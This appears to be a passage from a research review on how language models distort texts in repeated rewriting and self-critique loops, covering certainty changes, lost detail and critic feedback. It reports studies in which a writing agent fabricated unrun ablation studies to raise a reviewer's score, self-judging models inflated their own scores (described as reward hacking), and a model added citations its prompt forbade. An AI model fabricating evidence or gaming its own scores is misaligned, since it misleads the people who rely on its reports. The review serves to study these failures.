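The first term shrinks by about 60 per cent each round, so the curve gives edits of about 6.6 per cent in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 1.6 in the third. It then levels off at 0.7 per cent, which represents continuing small changes in punctuation and phrasing.

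| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts returned unchanged at least once in ten rounds | 94% | 100% |
| Average round at which this first happened | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% |

The gap between the first and last rows shows that, with random sampling, a text that the model returns unchanged once may still change later. A smaller test with 15 abstracts from 2020, before people commonly used language models for writing, gave similar results at temperature 0.

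To check whether the revisions kept the meaning, Wu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts. It rated all three versions 5 out of 5 for technical fidelity, marked the meaning as preserved in every case, and picked the tenth revision as the best every time. The average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 5.

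This is strong evidence that the edits die away, but much weaker evidence that the abstracts stayed accurate. Ten abstracts are too few to rule out occasional errors. If one abstract in ten had a damaged claim, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35 per cent of the time. All ten also came from the temperature 0 runs, so the judge never assessed the chains that kept changing.

Another weakness is that the judge gave each abstract an overall mark and did not check the claims one by one. People who judge whole summaries often overlook single unsupported sentences. Because every version received full marks, the scores also don't show whether the judge would have noticed an error. Planting some errors in the abstracts would have tested this. Wu and colleagues say that model judges are imperfect and that human experts would be a stronger test.

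Edit distance cannot fill the gap, because small edits can matter a lot. Deleting the word "not" from a 1,000-character abstract changes 0.4 per cent of it, well below the 2 per cent threshold that Wu and colleagues use as part of their test for whether a draft has settled.

Finally, the prompt discouraged change. GPT-5.5 could comply by returning the text as it was, whereas a model told to paraphrase must reword something every time. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a single direct paraphrase changed about 68 per cent of the text by a similar measure, more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5's first revision. The result from Wu and colleagues therefore applies to cautious polishing of short, finished texts. They did not test requests for livelier or more persuasive writing.

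### Losing detail without collapsing

Longer and messier texts are harder to preserve. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small open models from 2024 rephrase hospital records. In one part of the study, the models rephrased their own output for five rounds. After each round, the researchers trained prediction software on the rewritten notes and measured how well it performed two tasks.

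The first task was to predict whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days, and performance on it stayed stable over the five rounds. The second was to assign diagnosis codes from a list of about 8,000, which depends on much finer detail. Performance on that task declined gradually over the rounds, sometimes by a large margin. The rewriting seems to have preserved the overall picture of the patient but gradually lost the details. These tests would miss many fabrications, though, since a note with an invented date might still lead to the right diagnosis code.

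For a single round of rephrasing, Liu and colleagues also checked individual claims, using Gemini 2.5 on a small sample of notes.

| Model and method | Original facts missing from the rewrite | Claims in the rewrite that the original did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all sampled notes | 41% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long notes | 69% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, in chunks of about 150 words | 21% | 13% |
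| Mistral 7B, all sampled notes | 19% | 3% |

Omission was much more common than addition, but additions made up 3 to 10 per cent of claims, which is a lot for a medical record. Most of the errors were misreadings of the clinical context, and the models also confused times and measurements. In one case, a model mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates. Some errors were clear fabrications, such as names and dates that models made up to replace those the hospital had removed to protect patients.

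Splitting the notes into chunks reduced the omissions but increased the share of unsupported claims. The rewritten notes also contained many more claims, so the number of unsupported ones rose from roughly 10 per long note to almost 40. Liu and colleagues found that many of these arose when a chunk lacked some of the context and the model filled the gap with a plausible guess.

Even more details are lost in a summary-like task. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three public libraries and marked 26 details in it. They then ran 100 chains of 100 rounds with Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 rounds, and the number then held steady.

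Names, places and the main sum of money lasted best. Percentages, quotations, hedges and attributions disappeared much faster, so the final versions kept the story but lost most of the evidence for it. Asking the model to write up the final version for a human reader did not restore any of the lost details. People who read final versions found them more polished and credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

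Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked only details from the original article, so their count would not include invented ones. But the texts became much shorter, which suggests that the model was mainly condensing the article rather than replacing its content. The loss of hedges is part of a wider pattern, as Belem and colleagues found that changes in certainty also accumulate over five rewrites.

### People and models retelling the same stories

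Fritz Breithaupt, who led the three-person retelling chains described earlier, later worked with another team to compare people with ChatGPT. Their paper, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, used 116 short stories by members of the public, which 348 other people retold in chains of three. The team then gave an early version of ChatGPT the same stories and instructions, using separate accounts so that it would not have access to earlier versions of a story.

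ChatGPT shortened each story sharply the first time and then changed little. People shortened the stories more gradually, and 55 to 60 per cent of the words and concepts in each of their retellings were new. New words don't always add new claims, but people did make things up. One story is about a lonely, ailing man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He tries to talk politics with neighbours who aren't interested. In the second human retelling, the grandson is ill, and the wife prefers to be with him because she and her husband argue about politics. The original doesn't mention the grandson's illness or the couple's arguments.

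ChatGPT added nothing of this kind, but it lost a detail. In the original, the neighbours use work as an excuse to get away, while all three of ChatGPT's retellings present work as their real reason for declining.

People therefore invented more than the model in this experiment, but they had to retell the story from memory on a new screen, while ChatGPT had the text in its prompt. That advantage probably helps explain why Gemini kept 34 per cent of the details in the library article after 100 rounds, while people in Breithaupt's earlier chains kept 23.5 per cent after three. The texts and instructions also differed.

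Models and people are more alike in what they select. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran ChatGPT through transmission chains with material from earlier experiments on people. Like people, it favoured content that was negative, social, threatening or consistent with stereotypes. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural transmission, notes that models learn from text written by people and interprets the result as a sign that these preferences exist in human culture generally, not just in the laboratory. In a revision loop, a model can therefore slant a text by what it leaves out, even if everything that remains is accurate.

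### Which tasks add content

When a language model continues a text or writes a new one inspired by it, it always adds content. If the text is factual and the model has no other source, these additions are unsupported from the first round, and each later round builds on them.

The small models that Mohamed and colleagues tested produced more and more unsupported claims as they repeatedly translated or paraphrased text, although neither task is supposed to add anything. At least some of these claims were inventions. This study is the only one here that checked individual claims against the source over many rounds, so it provides the most direct evidence that models can fabricate in a loop without a critic. But the models were weak, and the damage was much smaller with closely related languages, a low temperature and a strict prompt. Current models would probably have lower rates, but the newer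 experiments did not count unsupported claims in the same way.

Condensing a text or passing on its main points mostly loses content. Rephrasing long records does too, but in the clinical notes even a single round can add false details, particularly where the model has to guess at missing context. Of these tasks, polishing changes a text the least, provided the prompt allows the model to leave good sentences alone. The number of rounds matters less than what the model is asked to do in each one. GPT-5.5 had almost stopped editing the abstracts after a few rounds, while a single request to continue a factual text is enough to produce unsupported claims.

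## Whether rewriting makes claims sound more or less certain

A rewrite can keep every name and number in a text and still overstate the evidence. One scientific paper reports that the happiness people feel on having a child "may be" strongest the first time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed "may be" to "is" when it paraphrased the sentence. Belem and colleagues, who give this example, found that most models raise the certainty of a claim more often than they lower it. With other models or other instructions, rewrites tend to lower certainty instead, and authors lose conclusions that their evidence supports.

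### Measuring a change in certainty

Scoring how certain a single sentence sounds is hard. One classifier trained to do this gave almost the same score to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something (0.997) and a version in which they "strongly support" it (0.999). Belem and colleagues therefore compared texts in pairs. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, received the original and the rewrite without labels and rated which sounded more confident on a five-point scale, with "no clear difference" as the midpoint. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the pair counted as a tie if the two answers favored opposite texts. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the judge found the rewrite either more or less confident than the original.

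To validate the judge, 129 people made the same comparison on a set of 240 pairs. They often disagreed with one another, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers still had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator.

Some of the measured distortion is probably noise. In an earlier test, a simpler version of the judge reported a difference in certainty in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, nine upward and four downward. But the judge alone doesn't seem to account for the tendency toward greater certainty. A classifier trained on human ratings found fewer changes overall, but also found more increases than decreases in the science paraphrases of four of the five models.

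### How often one rewrite changes certainty

The main experiment used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The five models paraphrased all of them. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and put the radiology sentences into simpler language.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
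|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When rewriting, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were exceptions. On science, both raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On radiology, GPT-5.4 nano leaned more strongly toward raising it, while Llama 3.3 mostly lowered it.

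Rewriting as news changed how certain the most sentences sounded, partly because of journalistic habits. One paper said that its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, and Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered". Journalists do this too, but the same judge found a change in only 24 per cent of the published news sentences about these findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and aims.

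Hedges add words, so a model that shortens a sentence may drop them. Shorter rewrites tended to sound more certain, but length was not the whole cause. Several models also raised certainty in roughly half of the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the original length.

Most of the changes were slight. If only the judge's "clearly" answers count, the distortion rate in news rewriting falls to between 4 and 16 per cent, although four of the five models still make claims sound more certain more often than less certain. A slight change that may be harmless in a magazine can still matter in a radiology report.

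Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 per cent of the findings, compared with 75 per cent for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 also erred more often in the opposite direction, making 31 per cent of the findings sound less certain and 15 per cent sound more certain. This fits the behaviour of later GPT models described below.

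A claim can also become too strong by covering too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that changed a result from the past tense to the present, turned a finding into a recommendation, or dropped a quantity, so that a result about some patients seemed to cover all of them. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion of this kind, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries did. These models are now old, but the result still matters for measurement because a summary can keep every "may" and still apply a finding to people the study didn't examine.

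### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds, and compared every version with the original. For the science findings, most of the change came in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. For the radiology sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 per cent of the sentences more certain after one round and 40 per cent after five. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed for any model.

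A reader who compared each version only with the one before might accept every change, even as a claim came to sound more certain. In one chain, a report that there "could be" tiny pockets of fluid around the lungs became a statement that they "may be present", and then that they "are present". In another, an opacity that "could represent" early pneumonia was eventually described as evidence of it. Sentences that came to sound more certain than the original rarely went back, while those that came to sound less certain were more likely to switch direction later.

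The radiology sentences may have drifted further because they had more expressions of uncertainty to lose, with 4.8 per 100 words against 1.5 in the science findings. The researchers had chosen half of the radiology sentences because they sounded uncertain, so the 40 per cent figure probably overstates the drift in an ordinary radiology report.

Random word choice does not explain the distortion. When the models always chose the most likely next word, distortion of the science findings rose by 9 to 20 per cent, mostly through increases in certainty. But a low temperature helped preserve facts in the translation chains of Mohamed and colleagues, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. The models and tasks differed, so temperature is at best an unreliable control for certainty.

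### Revising a paper to survive review

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models weaken claims when revising text. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked twelve models to revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review. The models received only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it came from. The study defines defensive writing as text that narrows or questions the original authors' claims without support in the material the model received. A typical example is an added sentence saying that the results "do not by themselves establish" some conclusion.

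Another model counted these unsupported qualifications and checked what happened to each of the authors' 482 claims. The original paragraphs contained 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.05 in Claude Opus 5.5's rewrites, 0.29 in GPT-5.5's and 0.94 in GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9 per cent of the authors' claims, either by denying them or by stating that nobody had shown them. No other model retracted more than 1 per cent.

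The effect was much larger in a loop. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a peer review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph to address the review. In a control chain, it only polished the paragraph each time.

| Chain and model | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, round 1 | Round 3 | Claims retracted, round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and revise: GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 10.8% | 10.2% |
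| Review and revise: GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.42 | 1.44 | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| Review and revise: GPT-6 Astra | 1.87 | 1.67 | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Review and revise: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Polish only: GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Polish only: GPT-6 Astra | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Polish only: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

After one round of review and revision, the three GPT models had retracted 11 to 25 per cent of the claims. In one paper, the statement that the network "has better stability properties" was replaced by a statement that the authors "do not claim" this. The chains that only polished the text stayed close to the originals throughout.

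Part of the explanation is the prompt, which told the model that no new experiments were possible and that it must not add new results, analyses or citations. When the model asked for stronger evidence in its own review, it could do little except qualify, withdraw or delete the claim.

Over three rounds, the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length. The share of retracted claims peaked in the first or second round for the GPT models, while Claude's started low and kept rising. The four models had dropped 7 to 9 per cent of claims entirely after the first round and 24 to 30 per cent after the third. Liao and colleagues read 12 of the dropped claims. The model had replaced about a third with a disclaimer, and about half had disappeared as it filled the paragraph with definitions and statements of scope.

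In the later rounds, Claude also added content, including citations to model architectures published after the original paper. Even if those publications are real, the paper's authors could not have relied on them, and the prompt had forbidden new citations. This is the clearest case of added content in these chains, but Liao and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

### Whether the caution was justified

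Two PhD students read the full papers to check whether the original claims were overstated and GPT-6 Astra was right to correct them. The model had made the changes in single rewrites, after being asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions. They agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. On the other four, they disagreed or gave another verdict.

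In one warranted case, the authors had explained a good result by the simplicity of certain datasets. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the comparisons did not establish this, and the paper never separates input length from other differences between the datasets. Of all the changes the students checked, not only the retractions, they agreed that 28 were warranted and ten were unnecessary. In one unnecessary case, the authors had concluded that the plain-language summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more than others. The paper's readability scores confirm this, but the model wrote that the evidence did not establish the degree of simplification.

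The added qualifications fared worse. The students examined 60 of them, including some by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 were redundant (true, but adding nothing new for a careful reader), 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

So the retractions look better than the label "defensive writing" suggests, at least in single rewrites. The students did not check the review-and-revise chains, where retractions were far more common, and the same proportion may not hold there. They were also less likely to call a change a retraction than the tracking model, which had marked 46 of the same claims as retracted, so the rates in the table are probably too high.

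Even when a retraction was warranted, the model was partly guessing, because it had not seen the rest of the paper. Such a retraction departs from the authors' paragraph but may bring the draft closer to the study's results, so whether it counts as drift depends on which of the two the draft is supposed to reflect. Someone who sets up a revision loop has to decide this, and a model that receives only the paragraph cannot check the results.

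### What reviewers reward

Many loops take their feedback from a model, so a tone that models score highly can affect every later draft, apart from any bias a model has toward its own text. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score two versions of each paragraph, one polished and one revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The second version scored 0.7 to 1.3 points out of ten higher for all four writing models tested. A third model then deleted only the unsupported qualifications from 144 of these revisions, and the average score fell by 0.8 points. The score fell more when more text was deleted, so some of the drop may reflect lost content.

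The AI reviewers also rated the revised versions as clearer. But four human readers, all PhD students in computer science, found GPT-6 Astra's revised paragraphs harder to read than the originals (5.1 against 5.8 out of seven for ease) and thought the authors sounded much less certain (3.4 against 4.4 out of five). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the qualifications had not hidden the basic content. Four readers are too few to settle how people in general would respond.

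Other AI reviewers also tend to score confident writing higher. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 conference papers in both a confident and a cautious style while keeping the scientific content the same. All six reviewer models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, 1.3 to 7 times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21 per cent of the papers, and only the cautious version of 3 per cent. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores with all three reviewer models tested.

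These results do not necessarily conflict. The cautious papers contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, but they named no new limitations. In the other study, the qualifications often stated something specific that the results did not show, and the reviewers saw only a single paragraph, with no further evidence. Reviewer models may reward specific limits and penalise a hesitant tone, though neither study tested this. A loop that follows an AI reviewer's scores could therefore make claims sound either more or less certain, and a higher score would not mean that the claims fit the evidence better.

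### How the wording of the request sets the direction

Liao and colleagues also varied the request while keeping the paragraphs the same. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, in single rewrites.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
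| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

Asking the model for accuracy had about the same effect as mentioning peer review, while giving it the goal of getting the paper accepted had much less. The effect seems to depend on whether the request leads the model to look for faults in the claims.

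The polish-only chains may be less stable than they appear, because the study counted added qualifications and softened or withdrawn claims but did not report how often claims became stronger. Polishing could therefore have removed hedges without affecting the published figures.

A slightly different request for polish does remove hedges. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 on cautious paragraphs about invented results, asking for versions "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions lost a hedge, gained a superlative or included an unsupported number. GPT-5.2 added only two superlatives but removed 55 hedges in 15 revisions. When rules tied the revisions to the supplied evidence, the models stopped adding superlatives, but about 60 per cent of the revisions still had at least one of these faults, mostly lost hedges.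 The test used only three paragraphs and a simple word count, so it is weak evidence of how serious the changes were. The results do suggest that asking for "compelling" prose leads to stronger claims, which asking for "polish" alone may not.

Asking for accuracy can also have opposite effects. It made GPT-6 Astra withdraw claims, but when Peters and Chin-Yee told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies in its summaries of medical abstracts, the number of summaries with generalised conclusions rose from 65 to 80 out of 100. The studies used different tasks and model generations, and nobody has tested the same accuracy instruction across both. Adding such an instruction to a revision loop may therefore not make the claims more cautious.

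A model asked to correct only grammar may still change a text's meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models this task with student essays. One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America is not ready for them. Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The prompt also contained an expert's comments on the essay, which may have encouraged larger edits. In a separate experiment, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on a model were far more likely to take a neutral position. However, they had chosen how much to use it, so they may have differed from the other participants from the start.

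The most direct remedy is to tell the model to keep the degree of certainty the same. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for the science findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, 40.1 per cent of paraphrases changed how certain the claim sounded, down from 50.6 per cent, and 41.9 per cent of news rewrites did, down from 64.3 per cent. With the first two instructions, rewrites still tended to make claims sound more certain. The third brought increases and decreases roughly into balance, but that is little help to someone reading a single claim whose certainty has changed.

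## Loops in which a model criticises and revises its own draft

A model told to polish a text can leave good sentences alone, but feedback from a critic gives it a reason to keep changing the text. The complaint is often that something is missing. Whether the next draft is better or contains something made up then depends largely on where the model can get the missing material.

### What Self-Refine achieved

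The case for self-criticism starts with Self-Refine, the cycle of drafting, feedback and revision described earlier. Madaan and colleagues compared its outputs with single attempts by the same model on seven tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| Task | Single attempt | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
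| Writing a text that includes 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Depending on the task, the scores measure how often people or GPT-4 preferred each version, the share of problems solved, or the share of programs made faster. Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over three models, the score for including the given words rose from 29 to 40 in the first round, 47 in the second and 50 in the third. Specific feedback also helped more than generic feedback at reversing sentiment, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

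In the tasks with large gains, the draft did not have to match an outside source. A livelier reply can use any suitable detail, and a critic can find a missing word by checking the draft against the list of required words. On maths problems, where answers are either right or wrong, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of these problems was that everything looked good. When an outside signal showed whether the answer was wrong, the gain was more than five points.

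The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* lists this kind of refinement among the remedies for hallucination, although the original study did not measure faithfulness.

### From a request for detail to a fabrication

A critic can cause a fabrication in four steps:

1. The critic's feedback says that the draft lacks something, such as a figure, an example or a test.
2. The writer receives this feedback but no new evidence.
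3. The writer supplies something plausible.
4. The critic, which has the same blind spots as the writer, approves the new draft.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes nearly this whole sequence in a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Some of the AI reviewer's comments asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what each part contributes. The writing agent often made up studies that nobody had run, and the review score went up. The reviewer could not have detected this without comparing the paper with the experiment files, so the higher score doesn't show that it shared the writer's blind spots.

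The developers tried adding an instruction not to invent data when feedback asked for something unavailable, and giving the writing agent the actual experimental results. The second remedy proved particularly important. A ban on invention may also make a text lose some sound content, as in the review-and-revise chains of Liao and colleagues.

The ablation studies cover only one system, and other evidence concerns separate steps of the loop. Some loops require criticism however good the draft is. The critic in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) must name exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements, a rule meant to prevent uncritical approval. But if a draft has only one real flaw, at least two of the three complaints will be unjustified.

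Feedback can also contain fabrications. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about the paper while helping to prepare and review it. The author noticed because the model's account of the experiment was inconsistent. A writing model that received the same feedback might have included those claims in its next draft.

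The second step is true of any loop without a source, a search tool or a way to run tests, so it needs no experiment. The studies below provide evidence on the last step, the critic's approval. None of them compares the number of unsupported claims in the same loop with and without a critic, so we can only infer how much fabrication self-criticism adds.

### Whether a model can judge its own answers

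Soon after Self-Refine appeared, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some reported successes had depended on outside help. Earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change an answer that was already right. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent.

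Huang and colleagues then removed the help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

| Model and task | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
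| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and many of the wrong options looked relevant. Huang and colleagues think that the request to find problems pushed GPT-3.5 towards another option. They tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell with every wording.

They also retested a task on which Self-Refine had succeeded, writing text that includes a list of given words. Self-Refine had raised the score from 44 to 67 using seven calls to the model, but its prompt for the first draft had explained the task less fully than its feedback prompt did. With a clearer first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. Some of Self-Refine's improvement therefore came from the fuller explanation of the task in the feedback prompt.

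Self-correction also assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one, which is often true for people. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models generate several answers to each question and then choose the best. If a model can judge its own work, its choice should beat an answer picked at random from the same set. The choice was not significantly better in 54 of 56 tests, which covered maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In one of the two exceptions, Llama 2 70B on trivia questions, accuracy rose only from 53.2 to 56.4 per cent.

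The result undermines the idea that a model can generally improve its drafts by its own judgement alone. But failing to find a significant advantage does not prove that there is none, and choosing among answers is a different task from commenting on one.

### Scores that rise faster than quality

A critic that keeps raising its scores while the text stays the same or gets worse is more worrying than one that merely misses errors. The rising scores will make the loop keep changing the text and count each change as progress, whereas missed errors alone would leave the draft no worse.

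Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this with a quantity they call self-bias:

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − the true score)

In one study, six models went through ten rounds of feedback and revision on translation, maths and writing sentences with given words. A new draft replaced the old one only if the model gave it a higher score. Translation scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. For three of the models, a graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba into English before and after the ten rounds. Self-bias, the amount by which a model's scores for its own translations exceeded the student's, grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations had not measurably improved.

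One sentence GPT-4 translated was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. Its first translation had "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but left the contradiction in place. GPT-4's score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11. In another example, a model's last draft of the same sentence described four sugar-free sodas that were very low in calories. The model invented the sodas, but the example leaves out the earlier drafts, so it doesn't show whether a revision introduced them.

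Some of the growth in self-bias comes from the rule for accepting drafts. If a judge's scores contain random errors, a loop that keeps the higher-scoring draft will tend to keep drafts that the judge has overrated, even if all the drafts are equally good. Drafts can still improve while self-bias grows. On the given-words task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every given word rose from about 2 to 20 per cent by the fifth round, though the model's own estimate rose much faster. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

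Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found the same gap in essay writing in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They had one model both judge and edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three people with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same criteria as the model.

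With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores for its later drafts rose.

Pan and colleagues suggest that judge and author exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but in their controls, sharing the conversation history seems to have mattered more than shared training. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, without the history of earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation also became statistically insignificant when judge and author saw different amounts of the history. Moving the critic to a fresh session might therefore help, even with the same model.

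The criteria also rewarded vivid detail. The author model knew nothing about the applicant's life beyond the essay, so it could make the essay more vivid only by rewording it or inventing details. Pan and colleagues did not check for invented details, so their result supports the last step of the sequence, undeserved approval, but does not show how often the author model fabricated.

### Defending errors and abandoning right answers

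A fresh session can also reveal errors that a model defends when they are part of its own text. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models usually gave a yes or no first and an explanation afterwards. When the answer was wrong, the explanation had to be wrong too. GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 was not a prime number because it was 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

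The researchers then showed each model its own false claims in a new session. GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of them as false, and ChatGPT 67 per cent. The models had made these claims to stay consistent with an answer they had already given, even though they could identify them as false. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made them much more accurate, but about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims. Current models usually reason before they answer, which removes the particular trap in these questions. Snowballing also happened within single answers, so its effect across rounds of revision can only be inferred. Such an effect seems likely, because the model's prompt includes any error in the last draft, just as it includes an early "no", and a request for more support encourages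 the model to justify that error.

Repeatedly questioning a model can make it give up a right answer. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions based on common misconceptions, followed by "Are you sure?" up to nine times. Accuracy dropped from about 70 to 45 per cent after the first challenge and stayed low. At that point, about 32 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and only about 12 per cent from wrong to right. In one case, the model correctly answered that Canada is independent, but when challenged it apologised for the confusion and said Canada was part of the United Kingdom.

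The model also became more overconfident. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated or computed confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.17 to 0.30. Krishna and colleagues blame the apology, which commits the model to changing its answer. Repeating the original question instead, or asking for relevant facts before a new answer, avoided much of the damage. A critic that always objects is similar to "Are you sure?" because its objections do not depend on whether the draft is wrong.

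### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these early studies are obsolete. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that covered 34 models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from law to mathematics, and each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements. A model could revise its answer over five turns. In one condition, it got no hint of what to change, much like the unguided feedback that Chen and colleagues gave to research agents. In the other, it got a list of the requirements it had missed. The table shows how often an answer met every requirement.

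| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

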